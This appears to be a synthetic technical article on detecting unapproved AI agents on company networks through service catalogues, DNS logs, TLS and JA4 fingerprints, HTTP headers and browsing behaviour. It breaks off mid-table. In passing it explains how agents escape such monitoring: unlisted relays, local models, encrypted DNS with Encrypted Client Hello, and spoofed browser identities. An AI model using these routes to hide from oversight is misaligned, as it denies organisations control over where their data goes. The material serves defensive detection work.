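# Detecting AI agents on enterprise networks from traffic, protocols and behaviour

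## What an AI agent is on a company network, and what monitoring can see

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. For example, an agent fixing a program opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, with products like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and other office workers are following. Many of them never ask their IT department for approval. Technology that employees use without this approval has long been called shadow IT, and shadow AI is the part made up of AI tools and agents.

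A company can look for AI agents on its devices, which security staff call endpoints, or in the network between those devices and the rest of the world. Network detection includes passive monitoring, in which the observer reads traffic without sending or changing any, and active probing, in which the observer sends requests or plants content and infers from the response what is there. Companies look for unapproved agents because, as Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI*, these agents send company data to providers with which the company has no contract, run a model's commands on machines that hold passwords and source code, and leave no way to tell afterwards which agent did what.

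### What counts as an agent

For detection purposes, Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that connects to a language model over the internet or on the same machine, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. Because the definition is based on what the software does, it covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines, even though the script has no installer, publisher or product name to search for.

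A plain chatbot returns text from a model, and the user takes any action. Chat products that search the web or run code do so on the provider's servers, so on the employee's laptop they are still just a web page. An ordinary script has tools and often a loop, but its programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance. Adding one call to a model, say to summarise a file, does not make the script an agent if the answer does not affect what the script does next. A scheduled job is a script that starts at set times, but an agent can run on a schedule too, so the schedule alone does not show which one is running.

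Agents also differ in where they work. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, distinguishes these web agents from computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, and from research agents, which search and combine many sources. All of them run the loop, and this affects their network traffic. A conventional program's requests roughly follow what its users do. An agent creates further work for itself during a task, and *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that its internal control flow can therefore shape the timing of its requests more directly than its users do.

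### One task as traffic

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent uses DNS to translate the name of its model service into a numerical address and opens a connection encrypted with TLS, as most web traffic is. It then sends the developer's request over this connection, along with instructions and a description of the available tools. Claude Code connects to api.anthropic.com, which Anthropic tells administrators to allow through their firewalls for model calls. Codex uses OpenAI's Responses API by default, though OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the address as configurable.

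The model returns a tool call, perhaps to run the test suite. The agent runs the tests on the laptop, which creates no network traffic. It then sends the output in a second call to the model, which returns an edit. The agent makes the edit, and a third call follows. If the repair needs a library that the laptop lacks, the agent starts a package installer, which contacts a package index and downloads the library. The agent may also use tools on a remote server through MCP (Model Context Protocol), the protocol by which agents discover and call tools.

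A network observer can miss an agent's web search and still see the agent fetch a page afterwards. *ANT*, a dataset of agent traffic (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), includes a run in which Claude Code, using a DeepSeek model, answered a question. Its web searches produced mostly traffic with the model service, because Claude Code hands searches to that service. When the agent fetched a page, DNS lookups and a download from the site also appeared.

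*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. On average, a developer's request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, and took 4.3 minutes. A minority of very long requests raises these averages, and the median request took 38 seconds and needed two tool calls. In both products, three tools accounted for more than 80% of the tool calls, and they mainly run commands and read or edit files. Most of the agent's actions therefore stay on the laptop, and only the model calls and whatever the commands download or upload reach the network.

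Model calls have much more input than output. Zhu and colleagues found a median of about 119,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier conversation per call and a median of 214 tokens of output. Providers cache the earlier conversation to save computation, but a client that sends the full conversation with each call still uploads it every time. At roughly four characters per token, that is close to half a megabyte uploaded for an answer of under a thousand characters. Ordinary web browsing, by contrast, sends small requests and receives large pages.

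An agent's traffic varies with the kind of work it does. Li and colleagues counted 276,417 flows across 3,114 runs, or about 89 per run. A flow is the packets that two machines exchange over one connection. Runs in which the agent produced code and similar artefacts averaged about 40 flows, while runs in which it operated interactive applications averaged about 219. When agents answered questions or assessed scientific evidence, the model service accounted for roughly 58% of the traffic.

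So a run usually has a stable part and a part that depends on the task. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for administrators of its Claude Science product, divides domains into a small, fixed set for sign-in, the model and the program's own literature search, and a larger, adjustable set for packages and research once the agent runs code. Even the stable part changes over time and includes hosts unrelated to a model. The August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Corporate proxy* listed separate hosts for Claude Code's usage statistics and its error reports.

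### Routes to a model, and agents that bypass the network

The developer's agent called its provider directly, which is the easiest case for an observer. Canale and Soulis describe several other routes:

- Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock resell providers' models under the customer's own subdomain, so the name of the model's maker need not appear.
- Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through one interface. The destination is then the aggregator, whichever model the agent uses.
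- Inference platforms such as Groq and Together AI host models whose weights are public.
- Gateways and relays stand between agent and provider. A relay passes the agent's requests on under another domain name, which may be one that no catalogue of AI services contains.
- Local runtimes such as Ollama and LM Studio run the model on the laptop. The agent talks to a port on its own machine, and the model calls cause no external traffic at all.

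Most agents let the user change the route their traffic takes with a single setting, so a company that knows its staff use Claude Code cannot tell from that alone where the traffic will go.

Other agents run entirely in a provider's cloud. GitHub's coding agent edits files and runs tests in GitHub's cloud, and the sessions in Anthropic's *Cloud environments* run in virtual machines, which send the agent's requests. The company network carries at most the employee's visit to the page where the task begins and the result appears. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents on GitHub, covers 554,496 workflow runs, with an average of 45.6 tool calls per logged session. The account behind a run identifies the agent (GitHub's own Copilot agent in 98.8% of cases), so a company has a good record of these agents on GitHub, but not on its own network. Traffic from laptops used at home or in a hotel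 also bypasses the office network unless the company routes it through a proxy client on the device.

### Where an observer can stand

Even when the traffic crosses the company network, different instruments record different parts of it. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, and the first message, the ClientHello, lists what the client supports. It normally also includes the name of the site the client wants (the server name indication, or SNI) in readable form, though a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides this name. An observer can also use the ClientHello to compute a client fingerprint, a short code such as JA3 or JA4 that identifies the kind of client software. To read the traffic after the handshake, a company needs TLS inspection, in which its proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again.

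| Vantage point | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Addresses, ports, times and amounts of data for each connection | Content, the program responsible, and the service behind an address that many services share |
| DNS logs | The names a device looked up, such as model services and package indexes | Whether and how much data followed; lookups that avoid the company's DNS server |
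| TLS handshakes | The server name, if readable; the kind of client software | Content; the provider behind a relay or aggregator; differences between programs that share a network library |
| Inspecting proxy | Whole requests and answers, including prompts and remote tool calls | Connections that bypass the proxy; local models; the process on the device |
| Endpoint | The process and user behind a connection, the commands it starts, installed tools, local models | Cloud agents; devices the company does not manage; much of what runs inside virtual machines |
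| Visited site | An agent's requests to that site, and its browser's characteristics and conduct there | The agent's model calls, its visits elsewhere, and often the person behind it |

The step from handshake to inspecting proxy is the largest in the table. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) sent simulated MCP traffic past the same monitoring tools with and without inspection. Without inspection, the tools recorded addresses, ports, handshakes and the size and timing of flows. Inspection let them record the names of the MCP methods and their parameters, including terminal commands, database queries and local file paths. A company that inspects traffic therefore collects a great deal of information about its employees' work along with the evidence of an agent. For this reason, Canale and Soulis left content out of their detector. They want to identify which agent somebody uses,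 which does not require knowing what the person asked it.

No vantage point in the table replaces the others. Endpoint monitoring can link a connection to a process and a person, which network records alone cannot do, because an approved application and an unapproved script may call the same provider from the same laptop. But an agent inside a virtual machine can escape a detector on the host while its traffic still crosses the network. Most sites that agents visit belong to someone else, so a company can monitor from the visited site only for its own websites and internal applications.

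### Four questions behind one alarm

"We found an AI agent" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. An investigator has to determine whether the traffic goes to a model, whether the client is an agent, which agent it is, and whether the company approved it.

The destination often shows whether traffic goes to a model. A lookup of api.anthropic.com is strong evidence, while a connection to an unknown relay is very weak evidence. But a chat client or a translation add-on may contact the same host as an agent, so identifying an agent also requires signs of the loop and the tools. These can be tool calls in requests at the inspecting proxy, or shells that the connected process starts on the endpoint. Agent Detector, an open-source program by Canale and Soulis, reports any process it finds connected to a model, but calls it a "probable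 agent" only if the process also has a shell or similar interpreter among its descendants. This rule is narrower than the definition of an agent, because it misses agents that edit files without starting a shell.

Identifying an agent by name requires evidence specific to the product, such as a file path, a publisher's signature or a distinctive request header. A home-made agent may have no name, and the most an analyst can then accurately report is that a Python script sends requests to a model and runs commands.

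Determining whether AI use is approved requires comparing what monitoring finds with the company's rules, because the same packets can be allowed at one firm and a violation at another. In Raconteur's *Unapproved AI use shows adoption is outpacing governance*, a strategic advisor at Okta, an identity software vendor, gives the example of ChatGPT use at a firm that subscribes to Claude. Rules may also distinguish between account types, even though an employee's private subscription and the company's own can use the same program to reach the same host.

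### How common unapproved agents are

Nearly all the recent figures come from companies that sell products for the problem, and they measure different things. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, on a commission from the vendor Token Security. It found that 82% of organisations had come across at least one agent they did not know about, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the vendor AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. For AI tools in general, the share unable to tell whether staff used unsanctioned ones rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. The survey covered 750 managers. Even among those who felt "very confident" of preventing unauthorised AI access to data, 72% had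 suffered such an incident within twelve months, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*.

Employee surveys mostly ask about all kinds of AI tools, not just agents. Okta's survey found that 52% of knowledge workers use unapproved tools. Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees found that up to a third use AI without IT oversight, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. A vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, quoted by Canale and Soulis, is more specific to agents and depends less on what people admit. It found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server on their machines, approved or not.

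None of these sources gives the share of a company's devices that run an agent, though a detector's usefulness depends on that share.

### What an alarm is worth

Recall is the share of real agents that a detector finds. The false-positive rate is the share of agent-free devices on which it raises an alarm all the same. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it is what the analyst who works through the alarms experiences. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and share of devices with agents *p*:

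precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all devices that correctly trigger an alarm, and the denominator adds the share that trigger one falsely. Suppose 200 of a company's 10,000 devices have agents, and a detector with 90% recall finds 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 other devices, and only 27% of its alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, there are 49 false alarms and precision rises to 79%. Precision of 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. When the target is rare, even small error rates can produce more alarms than analysts can handle, which Sohail describes as the base-rate fallacy of intrusion detection.

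The unit a detector classifies matters as much as its error rate. The example assumes one verdict per device, but *p* is much smaller when a detector judges single connections. If one connection in 10,000 comes from an agent, 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% give a precision below 2%.

A classifier can have high accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, and still miss most malicious runs. Li and colleagues tested how well 13 existing traffic classifiers separate malicious agent runs from harmless ones. All 13 scored above 90% accuracy, but seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Of the 209 runs in the test, 189 were harmless, so a program that labels everything harmless would score 90.4%. One classifier had the same accuracy and found only 15% of the malicious runs.

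A company can make its alerts more likely to be correct by monitoring groups where agents are common. If half the machines in a development team run an agent, the detector with the 5% false-positive rate reaches a precision of 95%, provided that its error rates stay the same. They may well change, because developers' machines run many build tools and automation scripts that are close to being behavioural twins of agents, which are programs that behave exactly as an agent does but connect to a service that is not a model.

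## Recognising agents by the services they contact

The simplest way to find an agent on a network is to look for connections to the services that run language models. When a coding agent on a laptop calls api.anthropic.com, the laptop looks up the name through the company's DNS server, connects to the address it receives, and normally repeats the name in its ClientHello, the first message of the TLS handshake. A sensor can compare the name in the DNS query, the name in the ClientHello and the address with a catalogue of model services. If any of them matches, the sensor reports which device contacted which service, when, and how much data followed.

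The server name is better evidence of contact than a DNS query because it is tied to a particular connection. An IP address is too, but many unrelated sites may share it.

### Two catalogues

Canale and Soulis published the catalogue that their Agent Detector uses. The November 2026 version has 184 entries. Most are exact host names, such as api.mistral.ai. Some are suffixes, such as \*.openai.azure.com, which covers every customer's subdomain on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Amazon Bedrock host names have a region name in the middle, so the catalogue uses a pattern for them. It also lists two IP address ranges for Anthropic's API.

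The entries fall into nine categories, which give a first idea of what kind of use is behind a match:

| Category | Entries | Examples | What contact suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 50 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | A program calls a model directly, though some hosts also serve chat or sign-in |
| Inference platform | 29 | Groq, Together AI | A program calls a hosted model with public weights |
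| Web assistant | 28 | Claude.ai, Perplexity | Usually a person chatting in a browser |
| Aggregator | 25 | OpenRouter, Poe API | A program calls a model whose maker the name does not reveal |
| Developer tool | 24 | GitHub Copilot, Cursor | A coding product, with or without an agent |
| Agent infrastructure | 11 | Browserbase, E2B | Something uses hosted browsers or sandboxes built for agents |
| Gateway | 8 | Portkey, Cloudflare AI Gateway | Model calls pass through an intermediary |
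| Relay | 7 | API2D, OhMyGPT | Someone uses resold access to a model |
| Model download | 2 | Ollama's registry, Hugging Face | The device may later run a model locally |

A few entries also help determine whether the use is approved. GitHub Copilot has separate host suffixes for personal, Business and Enterprise plans, so the server name can show that an employee is using a personal subscription. On Azure, the subdomain can distinguish the company's own account from someone else's if the log keeps the full hostname.

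Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps has a much broader catalogue, with over 31,000 cloud applications according to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*. Its categories include generative AI, model providers and MCP servers, but also accounting software, webmail and dozens of others, so the total doesn't measure how well it covers AI. Defender matches firewall and proxy logs to the catalogue. An administrator can upload the logs by hand for a one-off report or set up continuous reports. Investigating an application in more detail requires logs that contain the target URLs.

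By default, Defender cannot discover an application that is missing from its catalogue. If a company learns of such an application another way, for example by finding a relay during an investigation, it can add the application to Defender as a custom one. Defender then reports how many users and source addresses contacted the application and how much data they exchanged with it, which helps to measure how far its use has spread.

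Other vendors build similar lists into network equipment. Corelight expanded the identification of AI applications in version 29.1.2 of its network sensor, and Cloudflare's *Unmasking the Unseen* describes a company gateway that shows which AI application each user reaches.

All such lists go out of date. Microsoft warns that vendors add and change addresses, and use different ones for the web, desktop and mobile versions of a product, so one version may still work after a company blocks the application. Canale and Soulis list some renamed services under both names, such as the gateway Keywords AI, which became Respan. They found that an earlier version of their catalogue lacked Anthropic's IPv6 range, and they compare maintaining the catalogue to maintaining antivirus signatures. When a sensor finds no match, the catalogue may be out of date or incomplete.

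### Shared and dedicated addresses

Many model services, including OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, sit behind a content-delivery network (CDN). A CDN is a network of servers that answers requests for many customers' websites, often from the same addresses. If a flow record shows only a connection to a CDN's address, the site behind it could be a model service or an online shop.

A recent DNS lookup narrows this down. If the laptop looked up api.openai.com a few seconds earlier and received this address, OpenAI is the likely destination. But if it had also looked up an online shop and received the same address, the flow record alone doesn't show which one it contacted. Agent Detector assigns only low confidence to connections it attributes this way. Canale and Soulis saw no false alarms from shared addresses in their tests, but few of their harmless test programs used the same CDNs,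 so they don't claim a general error rate.

Some providers reserve addresses for their own service, which makes the address alone strong evidence. Anthropic documents the IPv4 range 160.79.104.0/23 and an IPv6 range, and a connection to either goes to Anthropic's API. Matching on the address doesn't require DNS logs, so it works even when a program uses a DNS server outside the company. The match holds for as long as the provider keeps the range. Agent Detector assigns medium confidence to such a connection without further evidence.

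Address ranges also need to be kept up to date. While the catalogue lacked the IPv6 range, the address check would have missed an agent that connected over IPv6. Dedicated ranges identify only direct connections to a provider, so they miss a program that uses a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, because it connects to Amazon.

The host name itself can also be ambiguous. The catalogue marks eight entries as shared because their hosts also serve ordinary traffic. One is huggingface.co, and a connection to it never gives more than low confidence on its own.

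### How long a DNS answer remains useful

Canale and Soulis measured how quickly DNS attribution fails when a detector relies on the device's own cache of recent lookups. Windows keeps each answer in this cache until its time-to-live runs out. Agent Detector searches the cache for model services and compares their addresses with the laptop's open connections.

For each of the four providers behind CDNs, the researchers started a synthetic agent that opened one connection and kept it open. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes and ran the experiment three times, for a total of 288 scans. All twelve connections stayed open throughout, but the detector attributed the connection to its provider in only 168 scans (58%), and in none after 295 seconds. An agent that keeps a connection open does not need to look up the provider's hostname again, so once the cache entry expires, nothing on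 the laptop links the IP address to the provider.

The DNS answers for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq were valid for up to 300 seconds, and connections to these services remained attributable for between two and five minutes. OpenAI's answers were valid for at most 60 seconds. The detector could attribute the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds the first time the researchers ran the experiment and for only ten seconds the next time. In the third repetition, it never did. An answer obtained just before the agent started in the third repetition was valid for another 43 seconds, but the agent's own answer, obtained a second later, may have come from a different DNS cache and been closer to expiry.

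In a second phase, the agents closed each connection two seconds after a call, as many programs do when a connection is idle. Every new connection then required a new lookup, and the detector attributed 25 of the 31 connections its scans caught. The researchers think timing mostly explains the other six, because some connections probably closed between their check and the scan.

A network sensor that keeps DNS logs avoids much of this problem. When a device opens a connection, the sensor can search its log for the latest DNS answer that gave the device that address, and label the connection with the name. The label stays valid until the connection closes, even if that is hours later and the laptop's cache is empty. If the sensor also records the server name in the handshake, it may not need the DNS log. Canale and Soulis suggest that a detector could keep its own record of lookups, which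 would require it to run continuously, but they did not test one.

A log at the company's DNS server also lets a detector match suffixes, such as the one for Azure's customers, because the log contains full names. The detector could not do this with the DNS cache on the version of Windows that the researchers tested, because it could not list the cached names and could only ask for names it already knew.

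The 295-second limit therefore comes from periodically scanning a short-lived cache and does not apply to network monitoring in general. Shared addresses are still ambiguous in network monitoring, however, and long logs can make the problem worse. A sensor that accepts only lookups from the last minute misses programs that keep using an address for longer. If it accepts lookups from the whole day, it may label a visit to a shop's website as a model call because the laptop received the same CDN address for a model service that morning. The log also doesn't help when the lookup never reached the company's DNS server, for example because the program used an outside one.

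### What Encrypted Client Hello hides

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an internet standard since March 2026, removes the true server name from the readable part of the handshake. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues describe how one ClientHello travels inside another:

1. The site publishes an encryption key, usually in its DNS records.
2. The client writes its real ClientHello, with the real server name, and encrypts it with this key.
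3. It places the result in an outer ClientHello, which contains harmless values and normally the public name of the server that receives the connection, such as a CDN's own domain.
4. The receiving server decrypts the inner message and completes the handshake with it, or passes it to the server that will.

If the server cannot decrypt the inner message, it answers the outer one. The client then does not send its data over that connection, but it can learn the current key from the reply and try again.

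An observer who reads the outer message learns which company runs the receiving server, but not which of the company's sites the client is contacting. Rescorla and colleagues call the group of sites that look the same from outside an anonymity set. Its size depends on how the operator assigns key configurations, because an observer can read each configuration's identifier. If a CDN gives every site its own configuration, each set has only one member. A model service is hard to single out when it shares a configuration with thousands of other sites.

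ECH also leaves the IP address visible, so it hides little about a service with a dedicated address range. A connection to Anthropic's range points to Anthropic whether or not the server name is readable. ECH matters most for services behind a CDN, where the address is weak evidence and detection relies more on the server name.

DNS can still reveal those services. If a device sends unencrypted queries, anyone on the network path can read the service's name. Encrypted DNS hides the query in transit, but the DNS server that answers must still read it. If laptops use the company's own DNS server, its log contains the name of the model service even when both the query and the ClientHello are encrypted. The log may also contain the request for the site's ECH key. The company can't see the service's name when a program sends encrypted queries to an outside DNS server and then uses ECH to reach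 a service behind a CDN. The company's sensor then records only a shared address, the CDN's public name, and the size and timing of the packets.

Rescorla and colleagues mention that companies that manage their devices can disable ECH by group policy or use TLS inspection. Group policy works only for programs that obey it, and a home-made agent with its own network library may not. A company that controls DNS answers could also remove the ECH keys from them, although a client that verifies signed DNS records can detect the change.

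Programs may send a dummy ECH field filled with random data to make real use less conspicuous, so an alert on every handshake containing the field would also catch clients that hide nothing. The effect of ECH on agent detection also depends on how many model services publish keys and how many agent programs use them, which the standard does not address.

### Services missing from the catalogue

Some tools look for traffic that resembles traffic to a model service, whatever the service's name. One is Knostic's *AgentSonar*, an open-source program for macOS and Linux. It records which process contacts which domain, taking the domain from the server name or from DNS, and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1.

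Users can define known agents, which receive a score of 1. For example, they can define one as a process whose name begins with "claude" and that contacts Anthropic's domain. Domains that users mark as noise receive 0. A built-in classifier, which has no list of AI domains, scores everything else from the shape of the traffic: the imbalance between sent and received data, small packets, long-lived or streaming connections, and a TLS handshake typical of programs. Users review high-scoring unknown pairs of process and domain and mark each as an agent or as noise, in effect building a catalogue from their own network. They can also share their decisions.

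Knostic's documentation gives one worked example, in which a process sends 1,000 bytes in ten packets, then receives 50,000 bytes in 300 packets over ten seconds, and the pair scores 0.8. The received packets average about 167 bytes, which would fit a model's answer arriving a few words at a time. But a short question to a chatbot would produce this pattern more readily than a coding agent in the middle of a long task, which may upload far more than it downloads. The documentation does not explain how the classifier scores traffic that is mostly uploads, and it reports no recall or false-positive rate.

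AgentSonar can also run on a proxy or on a copy of the traffic from other machines. In these setups, it usually cannot tell which process opened a connection, so users have to judge each connection by its domain alone. For recorded traffic, the documentation shows how to extract the server names and send them to the classifier. That example omits the packet counts and durations that the built-in heuristic needs.

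Other traffic clues are less specific. TechTarget's *5 clues your network has shadow AI* recommends looking for larger uploads than usual, requests at steady intervals, activity outside working hours, and new external services that match no known application. It also recommends checking outgoing requests for large text fields, which requires TLS inspection when the connection is encrypted. The article notes that backups, monitoring systems and scheduled jobs can produce the same regular traffic. Analysts need to know what those jobs normally do before they can interpret an unusual pattern.

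For now, such heuristics are best used to list domains for someone to investigate. In *Visibility and control over unsanctioned AI use*, Knostic itself advertises that its commercial product finds AI tools on the endpoint "rather than inferring from network logs".

### From contact with a model to an agent

Even a correct match shows only that a device contacted a model service. Consider again the company with 10,000 devices, 200 of which run agents, and suppose that employees use chatbots on another 2,000. A sensor that correctly identified every contact would list 2,200 devices, but it would be a poor agent detector because only 9% of them would run agents.

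Leaving out the web assistants helps, but agents and people chatting use some of the same hosts. Canale and Soulis's catalogue lists chatgpt.com as a model provider because OpenAI's Codex agent uses it, and people also chat there. Agent Detector ignores browsers, which it can recognise because it runs on the laptop. A network sensor would need other evidence to recognise them, such as the client fingerprint. A program that calls an API may not be an agent either. In the researchers' tests, a script with no tools that contacted Anthropic produced the same basic finding of model use as the agents that called the same service.

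A company can't tell an approved program from an unapproved one on the same laptop by destination alone, but it can if it routes approved agents through its own gateway. Direct contact with an AI provider is then a reason to investigate. TechTarget lists traffic that bypasses central gateways among its warning signs.

Matching fails when an agent uses a relay whose domain is not in the catalogue. Canale and Soulis include seven publicly known relay hosts, but an analyst who sees a name such as c-z0-api-01.hash070.com has no reason to suspect a language model. Their detector missed a test agent that had an unlisted relay written into its code. If a company later learns of a relay's domain, it can search whatever DNS logs it has kept for devices that used the relay.

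Matching on contacted services also misses agents that use local models, although scanning can find some local runtimes and downloading the model may leave a trace. A connection to Ollama's registry suggests that someone downloaded a model, but a connection to Hugging Face is weaker evidence because the site also hosts much else. Neither connection shows whether anyone ran the model, and a user can get the file from a colleague without contacting either site.

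## Fingerprinting the client program and the browser

The server name in a ClientHello can show that a laptop is contacting chatgpt.com, but not whether a person is chatting in a browser or a coding agent is at work. The rest of the ClientHello often helps distinguish the two, because browsers send different values from Python scripts or command-line tools. A sensor can use these values to compute a fingerprint such as JA3 or JA4 and compare it with the fingerprints of known programs.

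### How JA3 and JA4 work

The older code is JA3, which three Salesforce engineers published in 2017. It uses five fields of the ClientHello: the TLS version, the cipher suites (combinations of encryption algorithms), the extensions (optional features, including the server name), the elliptic curves and the curve point formats. JA3 first removes GREASE values, which are random placeholders that Google's software inserts to keep TLS flexible. It then lists the remaining numeric codes in the order the client sent them and computes an MD5 hash of the list, a 32-character string that changes completely if any part of the list changes.

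JA3 keeps a client's extensions in the order they were sent. According to SSLInsights' *JA3/JA4 TLS Fingerprinting Explained*, Google changed Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, in 2023 to shuffle its extensions on every connection. Sixteen extensions have about 21 trillion possible orders, so the same copy of Chrome produced a new JA3 code almost every time. The security company FoxIO published JA4 in the same year. JA4 sorts the extensions before hashing them, so shuffling no longer changes the result. This leaves fewer codes per browser and makes connections easier to group, according to Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint*.

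A JA4 code has three parts. Peakhour, a web security vendor, explains the rules with FoxIO's standard example, t13d1516h2\_8daaf6152771\_e5627efa2ab1:

| Piece of the code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | TLS over TCP; a q would mean QUIC, a newer transport protocol |
| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The ClientHello contains a server name |
| 15 | The client offers 15 cipher suites |
| 16 | The client sends 16 extensions |
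| h2 | The client's first choice for the protocol inside the connection is HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | The first 12 characters of a SHA-256 hash of the sorted cipher suites |
| e5627efa2ab1 | The first 12 characters of a SHA-256 hash of the sorted extensions, followed by the signature algorithms in the client's own order |

JA4 ignores GREASE values. The last hash covers only 14 of the 16 extensions because it leaves out the server name and the choice of inner protocol, which the first part already describes. The code therefore does not change when the same program contacts a different site.

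An analyst can read part of a JA4 code directly, but not a JA3 code. The documentation for an add-on to an open-source proxy, Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin*, gives a code that differs from the one above only in its last part, b186095e22b6. An analyst can tell from this that both clients offer the same cipher suites and the same number of extensions, but differ in which extensions they send or in their signature algorithms. A single browser can produce such a pair. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) lists one code for Chrome's first TCP connection and another for its reconnection, so a table of known programs needs several codes per program.

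Sorting also discards information. Chromium prefers a different cipher suite on machines that lack hardware support for AES encryption. JA3 preserves this difference, but JA4 removes the difference because it sorts the cipher suites too.

### What a matching code identifies

Programs usually rely on a TLS library to write the ClientHello, so the code identifies the library and often its version. *JA3 and JA4 TLS Fingerprinting Explained for Web Operators* names Chrome, Firefox, the download tool curl and the standard library of the Go programming language as families that the codes separate. A home-made agent and a nightly backup script have the same code if they use the same version of the same Python library with the same settings.

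The code is a poor detector on its own. Suppose 100 of the 200 agents in the company with 10,000 devices use one Python library, and 900 other devices use it for ordinary scripts. If the sensor raises an alarm for every device with the library's code, only 10% of its alarms are correct, and it still misses half the agents.

The code is more useful when combined with the destination. A connection to chatgpt.com with Chrome's code probably comes from a person, while one with a programming library's code probably comes from a program. This comparison would remove most of the 2,000 chatbot users who outnumbered the 200 agents in the earlier example. Many connected household and industrial devices also use HTTP/2, so the h2 in a JA4 code is not enough to identify a browser. A 00 in that position means the client named no inner protocol, which APNIC regards as a sign that it may not be a browser.

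Client fingerprints also help detect relays. An agent that switches from its provider to an unlisted relay contacts a new domain but keeps its TLS library. If a company has seen a rare fingerprint only in connections to model services, a connection with the same fingerprint to an unknown domain is worth investigating. A common library's fingerprint would match too many connections to check.

### What the HTTP headers add

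After the handshake, the client sends HTTP requests inside the encrypted connection. Each request has headers, which are lines of information about the client and the request. Only an inspecting proxy or the visited site can read them. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the site, so the site receives the proxy's handshake. To fingerprint the laptop's software, the company must examine the connection between the laptop and the proxy.

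The User-Agent header gives the client's name and version. It can identify an agent that names itself, but any client can write any name there. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes Amazon's complaint that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, identifies itself as standard Chrome. A User-Agent that names an ordinary browser is therefore weak evidence that a person is using that browser.

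The order of the HTTP headers is harder to notice and can be just as characteristic of a program. FoxIO offers a fingerprint for HTTP clients, JA4H, alongside JA4. Software can compute JA4H only if it keeps the headers in the order they arrived. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, one JA4 library omits JA4H because Go makes this order hard to obtain.

Comparing headers with each other and with the handshake gives stronger evidence than any single header. If the User-Agent names Chrome but the handshake matches a Python library, the client is not an ordinary copy of Chrome. Chrome also names itself in a second header, Sec-CH-UA, and its Sec-Fetch headers indicate whether it is opening a page, loading an image or sending a request made by a script. Some combinations of header values cannot occur in a real browser, such as those describing an embedded image that no page requested.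 Such a contradiction shows that the client is not what it claims to be, but a simple scraper can cause one as easily as an agent can.

### Agents that drive a real browser

Many web agents control Chrome or Chromium through automation software, so their handshake and most of their headers are the browser's own. *Whose Agent Are You?* tests whether a website can still recognise these agents.

The researchers built a seven-page site with five small tasks. Visitors had to enter an email address and find a button that worked, scroll through a panel, find a button that appeared only under the mouse pointer, answer a quiz whose hidden button labels contradicted the visible ones, and wait for a delayed confirmation. Six agents each visited the site 30 times. Three were the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running GPT-5.4-mini. The other three were computer-use agents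 from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). For comparison, 30 people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers each made 30 visits.

The handshakes did little to distinguish the agents. Most connections had a JA4 code beginning with t13d1516h2, as in the example above. The order of the cipher suites split the agents into two groups, but the researchers think this reflects the machines the agents ran on. Skyvern could be identified by its HTTP/2 fields, which 13% of its connections arranged in an order that no other agent used, probably because a second program was sending requests alongside the browser.

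The headers were more informative. In at least 93% of cases, the headers from AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT contained the word HeadlessChrome, the name of Chrome when it runs without a window. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT never sent the header that lists a user's preferred languages. AutoGen gave two contradictory browser names in 93% of its requests, and 89% of Browser Use's requests had impossible combinations of Sec-Fetch headers. Skyvern's headers looked most like those of a person's browser.

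The researchers also found a different header order on almost every page visit, and suggest that the agents rearrange headers as they reason. This is doubtful, because the browser, not the model, assembles the headers. The test site ran on a Go program, and Go makes the original header order hard to obtain, so the logging may have caused the variation.

A script in the pages recorded clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movement. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT work from screenshots, so they moved the pointer and typed the email address one character at a time. AutoGen and Skyvern placed the text in the field with almost no keystrokes. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer.

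The researchers then trained a classifier called Extra Trees, which combines the votes of 200 partly random decision trees. In each of 30 rounds, they trained it on 29 visits from each kind of visitor and tested it on the remaining visit from each. The table shows the results for each group of features. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Features | Number | Accuracy | Weakest result |
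|---|---|---|---|
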